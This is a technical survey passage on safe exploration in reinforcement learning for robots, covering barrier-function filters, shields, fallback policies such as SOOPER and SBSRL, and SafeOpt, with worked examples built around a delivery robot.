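Suppose the robot's policy proposes driving towards the edge at 1.2 metres per second when the margin is 0.5 metres. The filter reduces that speed by 0.7 metres per second and leaves any sideways motion unchanged.

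This filter assumes that the robot reaches the requested velocity immediately. A heavy robot with weak brakes does not, so its designers would need a function that also accounts for speed and stopping distance. In addition, a computer applies the rule at intervals, not continuously. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves that the margin then obeys nearly the same bound, with an error that vanishes as the intervals get shorter.

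Yang and colleagues tested whether an agent trained with such a filter can later work without it, since a filter on a real robot needs accurate position estimates, which are often noisy. They first trained four agents in simulation to steer a disc to a goal among randomly placed obstacles. One agent had the filter during training. Another had no filter but lost reward whenever its proposed velocity broke the inequality or differed from what the filter would have chosen. A third had both the filter and the penalty, and a fourth had neither.

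In 1,000 random test environments with the filter on, the agent trained with both succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time and the agent trained with only the filter 98.8 per cent. With the filter off, the agent trained with both succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time. The agent trained with only the filter fell to 38.7 per cent, below the 51.4 per cent of the agent with no safety training. An agent that trains with only a filter has little incentive to learn caution, because the filter corrects its mistakes without reducing its reward.

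The policy itself became cautious mainly because of the penalty. The agent trained with only the penalty succeeded 91.9 per cent of the time, close to the 92.7 per cent for the agent trained with both the penalty and the filter. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. Leaving it on after training also cut failures from 73 in 1,000 to 10.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine without a filter. The G1 walked round obstacles even when the velocity commands would have sent it into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, whereas with a policy trained without the barrier function it caught its feet on them and stumbled. They reported no success rates for these demonstrations. The G1 explored in simulation, where a fall does no damage, so the tests are evidence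 that learned caution can carry over to hardware, but not that the robot could have learned safely in the real world. The mathematical guarantee does not cover a policy that runs without the filter.

### What a known model is worth

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, compared agents that have an exact model of the dynamics with agents that must learn the dynamics. Their method trains one policy for the task and a backup policy only for safety. Before each step, a shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. If the risk is above the limit for that step, the backup policy acts instead.

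The limits for the steps add up to no more than the permitted total. This removes the fault in the five-squares example, because the robot's first move along the edge uses 0.04 of the permitted 0.05, leaving too little for a second.

The proof is based on the last step at which the task policy acted. Up to that step, the total risk is at most the sum of the earlier limits. After it, the backup policy is in control, and the remaining risk is at most the limit for that step. The limits add up to no more than the permitted total. The proof holds however good the task policy is, even if it has learned nothing yet. But it requires the backup policy to be safe enough at the start and the shield to compute the risks correctly.

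RECREG can compute those risks from exact dynamics that the designers supply, compute them from a model that the agent estimates by counting what happens after each action, or learn them directly from experience without a model. Goodall and Belardinelli guarantee safety from the beginning of training only when the designers supply the dynamics.

They tested the method in two small simulated worlds. Bridge Crossing is a 20 by 20 grid with lava on some squares, and a random move replaces the agent's choice 4 per cent of the time. Mini Pacman has 8,124 states, and the agent has to fetch a piece of food without meeting a ghost. The table gives results from the last 100 episodes of training, averaged over ten runs. The highest possible reward is 1 in both worlds.

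| What the agent has | Bridge Crossing: safe episodes (target 95%) | Reward | Mini Pacman: safe episodes (target 99%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dynamics | 100% | 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Estimated model | 99.8% | 0.997 | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Risks learned without a model | 99.8% | 0.998 | 89.4% | 0.912 |
| No safety method (Q-learning) | 36.8% | 0.303 | 39.6% | 0.989 |

In Bridge Crossing, the three versions of RECREG end up almost equal. However, two of them had to build up their knowledge during training with no guarantee of safety, and the final figures exclude any accidents along the way. In the larger world, the versions still differ at the end. The agent with an estimated model hardly ever fetched the food and still narrowly missed the safety target. The agent without a model fetched it most of the time but broke the safety rule in about one episode in nine, compared with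 three in a thousand for the agent with exact dynamics.

The theory also shows how much data it takes to replace a designer's model. Suppose the robot moves on a floor of 400 squares, with five possible actions on each, and has to estimate risks four steps ahead to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound in Goodall and Belardinelli's proof is then about 92 million trials of every action on every square. This worst case allows a move to end anywhere on the floor. If a designer states that each move can end in only five squares, the same formula gives about 4.5 million. At a risk of 0.04 per move, the robot lasts an average of 25 moves along the edge, so it would not survive either number of trials.

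Written rules can also refer to the past. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's rules is that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. An automaton with 32 states tracks how much time is left. Each state of the combined system consists of a game state and an automaton state, so the rule becomes an ordinary list of combined states to avoid. The drawback is a much larger model, with up to 32 times as many states.

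For games and camera-equipped robots, Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the exact model with a neural network that predicts what will happen next, so any guarantee depends on how accurate those predictions are. In a navigation task from OpenAI's Safety Gym, this cut the rate of violations from 0.056 to 0.005 but also lowered the average reward from 22.2 to 17.3.

### Removing one assumption at a time

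Liu (2025), in the thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, studied how the amount of domain knowledge affects safety. Liu started with robots whose designers know the constraints and the dynamics, then replaced this knowledge with learned substitutes.

The method for the first case, ATACOM, adds a variable to the robot's state for the margin left before each limit. It converts each action the agent chooses into a motion that keeps all these margins above zero. Every action available to the agent is therefore safe, so it can explore freely.

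Liu's talk of the same title describes a test in which a robot arm plays air hockey. The designers wrote 21 constraints to keep the mallet on the table and within its edges, the elbow and wrist off the table, and the joints within their range. A policy trained in simulation scored in 86 per cent of simulated attempts but only 12 per cent of attempts on the real robot. After 3,000 more attempts on the real robot, which took about 24 hours, its success rate was 71 per cent. In this case the designers' knowledge made it possible to train on the real robot, and that training recovered most of the performance lost in the move from simulation. But somebody has to determine and check the constraints for every task and know the robot's dynamics completely.

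Liu next replaced the handwritten constraints and kept the known dynamics. It is hard to write a formula for the distance between a robot arm and a moving person, so Liu trained a neural network to estimate it. The network needs training data that cover the ways the person and the robot might move. Another version learns the constraint while the robot learns its task. Liu reports that this agent had fewer violations and learned a safer policy, but this is a weaker result than staying safe throughout learning.

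In the last stage, Liu also stopped assuming that the dynamics were known, and used a neural network to estimate the probability that the robot will stay safe after each action. Liu presents this method as a way to obtain a safe policy by the end of training, and no longer as a method of safe exploration. The reason is that the method adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated safety of an action, because otherwise the agent would be too cautious to try anything unfamiliar. If the delivery robot had never been near a stairwell, this bonus would make it rate the stairwell as safer.

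*System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) lets experts state safety rules in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. One such rule requires the agent to keep a minimum distance from every object. A neural network predicts the next state, and the agent earns an extra point of reward if the predicted state obeys the rules.

In experiments with System III, the agent satisfied the constraints 95 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for two standard methods that adjust a penalty during training. A plain learning algorithm satisfied them 16 per cent of the time and earned a third more reward. System III only rewards the agent for following the rules and does not block any action, so the agent can still break a rule if doing so earns enough reward from the task. Its predictions are also poor at the start of training. The rules define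 harm, but the agent still has to learn from experience what leads to it.

### Where written knowledge runs out

Hard-coding is easy for the helicopter that Amodei and colleagues describe, but a program that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in far more ways. In 2016 they doubted that designers could hard-code a response to every failure, and they expected the difficulty to grow as agents became more autonomous. They added that even for the helicopter, a more general method would reduce the need for specialised engineering.

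Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) make a similar objection in *Learning to Be Cautious*. They call the usual practice of building task-specific safety information into an agent "error-prone" and a burden on practitioners. Their example is a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. Snow makes the tyres more likely to slip and also changes how the road looks. The delivery robot has the same difficulty on a polished floor, where a number that was right when the designers wrote it down is now wrong. They also argue that the design work grows with the complexity of the task, so it is greatest where guarantees would be most useful. They propose that agents learn caution from their own uncertainty instead.

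Omissions are more serious when an agent seeks reward, because it tends to use whatever freedom its rules leave. The drone with a permitted risk of 0.05 flew between the buildings because that route was shorter and its shield allowed it. If the designers had left a power line off the map, the shield would not have kept the drone away from it.

Domain knowledge also transfers poorly, sometimes even between two tasks for the same machine. For the G1, Yang and colleagues wrote one barrier function for the distance between the robot and an obstacle, and another for the distance between its foot and the front of the next step. Each function used its own simplified model of the robot's motion. Neither would help the G1 with a different task, such as carrying a tray past a person.

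Sometimes the knowledge does not exist. The designers of the delivery robot can measure the corridor, but they may lack reliable data on how slippery it is on a rainy day or how a startled visitor will move. They can assume the worst, as the worst-case shield does, but the robot may then be unable to do its job. Barez and colleagues, who favour expert rules, concede that these remain difficult to produce and depend on the domain. Liu lists extensive domain knowledge as a requirement of safe exploration and says that such methods do not scale to complex systems.

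One argument for explicit rules is that people can inspect them. A building manager who reads that the chance of a slide is 0.04 can ask where the figure came from, have someone measure it on the same kind of floor away from the stairs, and correct it. Barez and colleagues wanted rules that people could easily understand for this kind of reason. The Mini Pacman agent that learned its risks without a model has no written probability to correct. When it breaks the safety rule in one episode out of nine, its designers can train it for longer or change the method, but they cannot look up the wrong estimate and replace it.

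Inspection is also easier when the safety component is separate from the part that learns. The proof for RECREG with exact dynamics holds for any task policy, so an auditor who has approved the rule, the model and the shield does not need to repeat the inspection each time the agent learns. If a single neural network handles both the task and safety, every update could change how safe the agent is.

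This reply is stronger against wrong entries than against missing ones. An auditor can check each stairwell on the floor plan against the building, but has to think of glass doors to notice that one is missing from the plan. Large models are also hard to audit because nobody can read a billion states one by one. An auditor would have to examine the program that generates the states and the assumptions behind it, and would need measurements to determine whether those assumptions still match the building.

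## A known safe policy to fall back on

The staff of an office building can check one corridor, even though an auditor could not check a billion states. If the staff know one safe way for the delivery robot to behave, its designers don't need to list every danger in the building. The robot can try something new as long as it could still switch back to the safe behaviour in time. To judge that, it needs some knowledge of the dynamics, but not the exact model that a shield needs.

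### Exploring only where there is a way back

An environment is ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually undo every mistake. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, but most physical systems are not ergodic. They compare safe exploration to a novice learning to fly a model helicopter. The novice lifts it slightly and puts it down again, always staying low enough that it would land safely if the motor stopped.

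Their method turns this caution into a constraint. The agent has a home state $s_0$, and somebody may recall it at a random time $T$. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_P\big(\text{following } \pi_o \text{ until } T \text{ and then } \pi_r \text{ leads to } s_0\big)\Big]\ge\delta .$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible version $P$ of the dynamics. For the delivery robot, home is the charging dock. With $\delta = 0.98$, the robot may roll down a ramp only if it would still have at least a 98 per cent chance of getting back to the dock.

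The agent needs a belief that lets it learn about a move before making it. Moldovan and Abbeel's simplest test is a grid in which each square has an unknown height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and from each square it sees the heights of the squares around it. A square's height affects every move into and out of it, so seeing one height gives the agent information about several moves. If the agent treated its uncertainty about each move as independent, it could only learn whether a drop was a trap by going down it.

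The same return policy also has to work across the whole belief. Suppose the robot could go through a one-way door into a room with two other exits. One leads back to the dock and the other to the stairwell, and the robot does not know which is which. A safe way home certainly exists, but the robot has only an even chance of choosing it.

Planning with average dynamics can hide this kind of risk. Suppose the only way home leads over a step, and the robot's model gives an 80 per cent chance that the step is low enough to climb. If the step is too high, trying again will not help, so the true chance of getting home is 80 per cent. A planner that uses average dynamics gives each attempt an independent 80 per cent chance of success, so it calculates that a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home.

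Moldovan and Abbeel correct the error with a penalty for uncertainty. In this example, the penalty is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ for each attempt. The estimated chance of return, $v$, then satisfies

$$v = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2\,v - 0.32,$$

which gives $v = 0.6$. The estimate is too cautious, since it doubles the chance of being stranded from 20 to 40 per cent, but it never makes a policy look safer than it is. Moldovan and Abbeel accept this loss because the exact test is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With the penalty, the agent solves two manageable problems. It computes the best return policy, with a lower bound on the chance of getting home from each state, and then looks for the most informative exploration policy that keeps this bound high enough.

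They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a real stretch of Martian terrain, 2 kilometres by 1. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Its initial belief came from height measurements taken from orbit, accurate to about a quarter of a metre. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units of entropy. Requiring a 98 per cent probability of return raised the reduction to 7,680, and requiring 70 per cent raised it to 35,975. A 98 per cent constraint based on average dynamics did as badly as no constraint. In this environment, caution helped the rover learn more because it could not keep exploring once it was stuck.

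No policy could guarantee a return on this terrain. A robot that returns home may also have done harm on the way. The delivery robot could knock over a visitor and then drive back to its dock, and by this definition the trip would be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel's method can also limit the chance of leaving a set of approved states and actions, but somebody has to specify that set.

### Slack

A different approach is to ask how much harm the agent can afford. Suppose the cost limit for each episode is an average of 10, and the fallback policy costs 4 on average. Its slack, the amount by which it stays below the limit, is 6. Suppose also that an exploratory episode costs at most 100, whatever the agent does. If the agent explores in a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of episodes and uses the fallback in the rest, its expected cost stays within the limit as long as

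$$4(1-p) + 100\,p \le 10, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \le \frac{6}{96} = 0.0625 .$$

The agent can therefore explore in one episode out of 16 without knowing where any danger is. Its designers need to know only the limit, the cost of the fallback and the highest possible cost of an episode. If the fallback costs 9 instead of 4, the slack is 1 and the agent can explore in only one episode out of 91. If later data show that a particular exploratory policy costs at most 20, the agent can use that policy in 37.5 per cent of episodes with the original slack.

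The calculation fails if a single error can be arbitrarily bad. If the worst episode has a loss of $C$, the permitted fraction is $6/(C-4)$, which is about 6 in a million when $C$ is a million. If $C$ has no upper limit, only $p = 0$ is safe. Liaw and Plaut's first theorem holds for the same reason, since one try in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation can lose more than the agent could ever recover.

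Assigning a finite penalty to a catastrophe does not solve the problem, because small risks add up. With a 1 per cent risk of a fall in each episode, the delivery robot has a 63 per cent chance of falling within 100 episodes. The limit on permitted risk therefore has to cover all the episodes of the robot's working life. If the limit is 1 per cent over 1,000 episodes, each episode can use only about 0.001 per cent.

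For bounded costs, knowing a specific safe policy makes a large difference. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent with a known, strictly safe policy can avoid all violations with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like. Its regret over $K$ episodes still grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the designers know that such a policy exists but not what it is, the agent can only keep its total violation below a fixed bound.

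The agent knows least about costs in the first episodes. For this reason, *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) assumes that the agent knows a safe policy and its cost, and observes that many real applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) likewise gives its agent a baseline policy that satisfies the safety constraint by a known margin.

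### How SOOPER decides when to switch

An agent that flips a coin before each episode does not use what it learns along the way. The method of Wendl and colleagues, called SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), decides at every step whether it can still afford to explore. To do so, it maintains a set of plausible models of the dynamics. In episode $n$, a model $\tilde f$ belongs to the set if its predictions satisfy

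$$\lvert \tilde f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)\rvert \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$, and if it also satisfied the corresponding inequalities in all earlier episodes. Here $\mu_n$ is the best current prediction of the next state, $\sigma_n$ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and $\beta_n$ sets how wide the margin has to be. As the agent collects data, the uncertainty shrinks and models drop out of the set.

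The initial set of models represents the agent's prior knowledge. If this knowledge comes from a simulator, the designers also have to supply a bound $u(s,a)$ on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real machine does. The set then contains every model within $u$ of the simulator, and the fallback policy has to stay within the cost limit in all of them.

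Suppose the simulator predicts that the delivery robot needs 1.2 metres to stop, and the designers are sure the error is at most 0.3 metres. A fallback that always leaves at least 1.5 metres to stop is then safe in every plausible model. If the error bound were 5 metres, perhaps only staying in the dock would be safe in all of them. If the designers chose a bound of 0.3 metres but the robot needed 1.8 metres to stop, the true dynamics would lie outside the set of plausible models and the guarantee would not apply.

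Before each exploratory action, SOOPER estimates how costly it could be to take that action and then follow the fallback. In principle, this is the highest expected cost in any plausible model, but computing that maximum is intractable. SOOPER uses the best current model instead and adds a charge for uncertainty:

$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

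The sum starts with action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the fallback. Wendl and colleagues prove that, if $\lambda$ is large enough, $Q_n$ is at least as high as the worst case. The agent takes the exploratory action $a_t$ only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d ,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode and $d$ is the limit. Otherwise the fallback takes over and stays in control until the episode ends.

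Suppose each bump against furniture costs 1, the limit is 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$. After five steps, the delivery robot has a discounted cost of 3, and its policy proposes a shortcut between some desks. The best model predicts a cost of 6 for taking the shortcut and then following the fallback. The discounted uncertainty along the way adds up to 4, and $\lambda$ is 2, so $Q_n = 6 + 2 \times 4 = 14$. Since $0.9^5$ is about 0.59, the total is

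$$3 + 0.59 \times 14 \approx 11.3 .$$

This is above 10, so the fallback takes over. Without the charge for uncertainty, the total would have been about 6.5 and the robot would have gone ahead. Suppose that the robot later collects data near the desks, which reduce the uncertainty from 4 to 2. If everything else is the same, $Q_n$ falls to 10 and the total to 8.9, and the robot takes the shortcut. (How much data from one place reduce the uncertainty in another depends on what the model assumes about similarity.)

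The safety proof relies on the fact that, at the start of an episode, the fallback alone satisfies the limit in every plausible model. Each exploratory action must then pass the test, which includes the cost of switching to the fallback immediately afterwards. The agent's expected total cost is therefore below $d$ if it switches at the next step, and its accumulated cost never reaches $d$ if it never switches. This holds in every episode as long as the true dynamics remain in the set of plausible models, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the designers choose $\delta$.

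### Learning not to need the fallback

The switching rule keeps the agent safe but gives it no reason to find routes that avoid a switch. Wendl and colleagues therefore train the exploratory policy in the learned model. Whenever an action would trigger the fallback, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the fallback would have earned from that point. If that estimate is 12 and a safe detour would earn 20, the agent learns to take the detour.

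This training needs no separate cost constraint, because the early endings already contain the safety information. The agent can try dangerous behaviour in simulation, and the switching rule prevents it from doing so in the real environment. In an experiment without early endings, the agent continued to incur high costs, because its training included no signal that it was triggering the fallback.

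The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. It needs this bonus because the best policy may look too risky at first. If the delivery robot only chose the best route it could already show to be safe, it might never collect the data needed to show that the shortcut is safe too. Earlier methods often began with a pure exploration phase, during which performance could be arbitrarily poor. SOOPER explores while it works on the task, and Wendl and colleagues prove that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the dynamics are simple enough to learn.

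### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs use four numbered assumptions, which the table restates for the delivery robot. In the table, a Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and estimates the uncertainty of its prediction at every point. The RKHS norm measures how complex a function is relative to such a model.

| Assumption | What the designers have to know | What happens if it is false |
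|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve | Slips are mostly small, and one slip does not make the next more likely | The proof does not cover the robot, though it may still be safe |
| Dynamics, reward and cost change gradually, at known maximum rates | A slightly different position or speed has only a slightly different result | The proof does not cover sudden changes, such as the edge of a stairwell |
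| The RKHS norm of the dynamics is below a known number | The robot's motion is no more complex than the model allows for | The true dynamics may lie outside the plausible set |
| The fallback satisfies the limit in every initial model, and from any state costs no more than the best safe policy | One cautious routine works despite the uncertainty | If it breaks the limit, the robot is unsafe; if it is only costlier than the best policy, the robot stays safe but may never find that policy |

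Some of these assumptions fail in Wendl and colleagues' own tests. In one navigation task, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard zone instead of changing gradually. They also tested the bell-curve assumption by adding uniform random noise to the agent's actions. SOOPER stayed within its limits even with noise of up to 0.25 on actions that range from −1 to 1, which suggests that a cautious fallback can tolerate some violations of the theory's assumptions.

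The guarantee covers average cost. It assumes that the cost of each step has a maximum and that somebody returns the robot to a starting position after every episode. The fallback keeps costs down but, unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's return policy, does not have to bring the robot back. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets between episodes as an open problem.

### Tests in simulation and on a race car

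Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and Primal-Dual on five simulated tasks, which included walking, balancing a pole and driving a car around obstacles. SAILR is an earlier safe exploration method that also relies on a backup policy. CRPO and Primal-Dual are standard ways of solving a CMDP and don't guarantee safety during learning. All four methods started from the same cautious policy, which came from a simulator with slightly wrong dynamics. For the car, the simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground, which the test environment included.

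SOOPER satisfied the cost limit throughout learning in all five tasks. In each task, it performed at least as well as every other method that satisfied the limit. The cost estimates were averages over 128 runs of each policy, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

A separate experiment tested whether a fallback has to be useful for the task as well as safe. A simulated robot had to reach a target half as wide as the one it had trained on. SOOPER used the policy for the wider target as its fallback, while SAILR used a handwritten routine that braked. Both kept within the limit, so braking was enough for safety, but SOOPER learned faster. Two variants that used a fallback only for safety, and learned the task from scratch, failed to master it within 200 episodes. A fallback that could already do part of the task therefore also helped the agent learn.

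Wendl and colleagues then let SOOPER learn on a real remote-controlled race car, which receives 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so a hard crash counted for more than a light touch. The first fallback came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning and ended with about twice the reward of that first fallback.

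These experiments used a practical version of SOOPER that estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. The proof assumes that the plausible set contains the true dynamics, and nobody has proved that this holds when the networks define the set. The race car results are good evidence that the switching rule works on a fast machine, but the probability in the theorem does not apply to the car.

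### Sampling plausible worlds

SOOPER's charge for uncertainty is a stand-in for the worst plausible model, and it can make the agent more cautious than it needs to be. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a finite number of sampled models. Four of SOOPER's six authors also worked on this method, known as SBSRL. Before each episode, the agent looks for a policy that satisfies the cost constraint in every sample, with a small margin to spare:

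$$J_c(\pi, f^{m}) \le d-\Delta_\zeta \quad\text{for } m = 1,\dots,M .$$

$J_c(\pi, f^m)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ in the $m$-th sampled model. The agent does not have to find the worst of infinitely many models or add up uncertainties along a route. For the delivery robot, the samples might include one model with a slippery floor and one with weak brakes. The robot takes the shortcut only if it would stay within the limit in both.

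The proof requires at least one sample to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ then covers the remaining difference, $\zeta$. Getting such a sample can take an enormous number of draws. If each sample has a 0.7 per cent chance of being close enough for one state variable, about 430 samples give a 95 per cent chance that at least one is. The race car has seven state variables, and the same sample must be close for all of them, which raises the number to about 3.6 quadrillion.

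The margin has to come out of the slack of the initial safe policy. In a simple case with one state variable, Vignola and colleagues' formula for the margin is

$$\Delta_\zeta=\frac{\zeta\,T^{2}\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost of one step and $\sigma_w$ the size of the random disturbances. Take the earlier example with a slack of 6 and a maximum cost of 100, spread over 100 steps. If disturbances are about 10 centimetres, one of the samples has to match the robot's true motion to within 0.06 millimetres. Even a generous slack allows very little error, because small errors in the model add up over an episode.

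Vignola and colleagues concede that their bound is conservative, and in practice they used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks. They tested the Gaussian process version on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model violated it in both tasks. In these tests, they drew a fresh random prediction at each step, which is faster than sampling whole models, but their proof does not cover this method.

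Vignola and colleagues also compared the neural network version of SBSRL with SOOPER on five larger simulated tasks, with 25 runs of each. SBSRL stayed within the limits and earned more reward than the other safe methods. They then trained it on the same kind of race car used to test SOOPER, for 75 episodes in each of three repetitions. It improved on the initial policy and kept its average cost within a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs during training. They call the neural network version a heuristic to which their theorems do not apply.

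SBSRL also makes the agent explore by requiring each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, rather than by adding a bonus to the reward. If the policy that looks best already meets this requirement, the agent follows it. Exploration stops when no safe policy can meet the requirement, because little is left to learn.

The agent may still miss the best policy, because the proof covers only policies that it can reach from its initial safe policy through a continuous series of safe ones. Suppose the delivery robot knows a safe route to the left of a pillar, but a better route passes to the right. If the robot can change its route only gradually, it would have to try routes that hit the pillar before reaching the better one, so it may never discover it.

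Vignola and colleagues state that without prior knowledge, safety during exploration is "generally ill-posed", because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the dynamics. They assume a bound on the initial model's error and at least one policy that is safe, with slack, in every model within that bound. The theory applies whether the model comes from a simulator or from recorded data, as long as the bound is correct.

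### Where the fallback comes from

The simplest fallbacks are handwritten, such as braking or staying in the dock. Others come from an existing controller. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* adds that an agent can imitate expert demonstrations or train a policy to lower its cost. Training such a policy outside a simulator raises the original problem again, because the policy is not yet safe while it is still learning.

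A fallback trained only on recorded data may still depend on engineers' earlier work. Wendl and colleagues repeated their race car experiment with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes, of real driving. SOOPER again improved on the fallback and stayed within the limit. But to make those recordings, they drove the car with a policy they had trained in the physics-based simulator.

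The bound on the sim-to-real gap also depends on the particular machine. To make their simulated fallbacks cautious, Wendl and colleagues trained them in many versions of each simulator. They varied the length of the pole and the strength of the motor in the pole-balancing task, and friction and the strength of the hip joints in the humanoid task. People chose which quantities to vary and by how much. If the real robot differed in some other way, such as a delay in its sensors, training across those ranges would not ensure that the fallback was safe.

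A bound on the simulator's error is a different kind of domain knowledge from a map of dangers. The designers of the delivery robot can say that their simulator is wrong about stopping distances by at most 0.3 metres without knowing how the robot will eventually make its deliveries. They check one cautious routine instead of every route, and the agent finds the other safe routes itself. However, an error in the bound can undermine the safety guarantee everywhere, whereas an error in the map affects only the places it describes.

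The amount of work also depends on the fallback. If the delivery robot moves to a new building, "stay in the dock" remains safe as long as the dock is not in somebody's way. A route along a particular corridor does not carry over, so somebody has to check a new one. A fallback trained in a simulator needs a model of the new floor and possibly a new bound. In all three cases, somebody still has to define the cost. SOOPER can learn to predict costs from experience, but people decided that hitting a tyre counts as harm and that driving past it closely does not.

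A poor fallback can also make an agent less safe. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recovery policy trained in advance takes over when a simulated walking robot is close to falling. The method is meant to reduce falls during training, not eliminate them, and it tolerates a recovery policy that sometimes fails. But with very poor recovery policies, the two-legged Walker2D robot had about three times as many falls as with PPO alone and did not learn to walk.

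A policy that is safe when started from the states where people tested it may be useless in the states where the agent needs it. For example, the delivery robot's corridor routine may work perfectly when it starts in the corridor, but when the robot is moving at full speed one metre from the stairs, the routine helps only if it can stop the robot within that metre.

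## Knowing which situations behave alike

A successful test in one corridor is evidence about the next corridor only if the two are alike. Designers can often say how places are alike without knowing where the dangers are. They may know that the slope of a floor changes gradually, or that a robot moves the same way on one tiled floor as on another. The delivery robot can then use its observations to judge places it has never visited.

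### How a safe set grows

Suppose the robot may drive only where the floor slopes by less than 5 degrees. Let the safety value be 5 minus the slope, so the threshold is 0. At its starting point the robot measures a slope of 2 degrees, so the safety value is 3. If the Lipschitz bound is 2 degrees per metre, the value stays above the threshold for at least 3 / 2 = 1.5 metres in every direction.

The robot can drive to any point in this circle, measure again and draw a new circle. If the value is 2 at a distance of 1.2 metres, the robot can add everything within 1 metre of that point to the safe set, which then extends up to 2.2 metres from the start. If the value there is only 0.6, the lowest that the bound allows, the new circle has a radius of 0.3 metres and reaches no further in that direction than the first. The safe set therefore grows quickly over level ground and slowly near steep ground.

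If the designers wrongly set the bound at 1, the robot treats every point within 3 metres as safe, although the slope at that distance could be as much as 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 degrees. This circle has four times the area of the correct one, so the outer three-quarters of it has not been shown to be safe.

A bound of 4 would keep the robot safe, but the first circle would have a radius of only 75 centimetres. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) observes that a worst-case bound chosen in advance is typically so large that the safe set cannot expand. Designers who want the robot to do useful work therefore have a reason to choose a lower bound, which may be too low to keep it safe.

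### SafeOpt

Real measurements are noisy, so one reading does not give the exact safety value. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) handles this noise with an algorithm called SafeOpt. One of its applications was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Some patterns help and others could hurt, but similar patterns tend to have similar effects. SafeOpt starts from a "seed", a set of choices that includes at least one safe choice.

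A Gaussian process predicts the safety value of each choice $x$, with mean $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ and uncertainty $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ after $t-1$ tests. SafeOpt computes the interval

$$\mu_{t-1}(x)\pm\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$$

and keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals for $x$. Let $l_t(x)$ be the lower end of what remains. SafeOpt certifies a new choice $x'$ if some choice $x$ that it has already certified satisfies

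$$l_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two choices and $h$ is the threshold.

Suppose the robot's interval at the starting point runs from 2.4 to 3.6. With $L = 2$, the robot can certify points within 1.2 metres. If repeated measurements narrow the interval to between 2.8 and 3.2, the radius grows to 1.4 metres, so the robot can enlarge its safe set without moving.

To decide what to test next, SafeOpt considers choices that might be the best one and choices that might enlarge the safe set if their true value were at the upper end of the interval. It tests the one with the widest interval. With a high probability that the designers choose, it never tries an unsafe choice and eventually finds a safe one nearly as good as the best it can reach from the seed. If a better choice lies beyond an unsafe region that the circles cannot cross, SafeOpt will not find it.

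The proof requires both an RKHS norm bound and a Lipschitz bound, and the intervals it uses are very wide. Researchers often fix the width at two or three standard deviations instead, which speeds up learning, but the proven probability of safety no longer holds.

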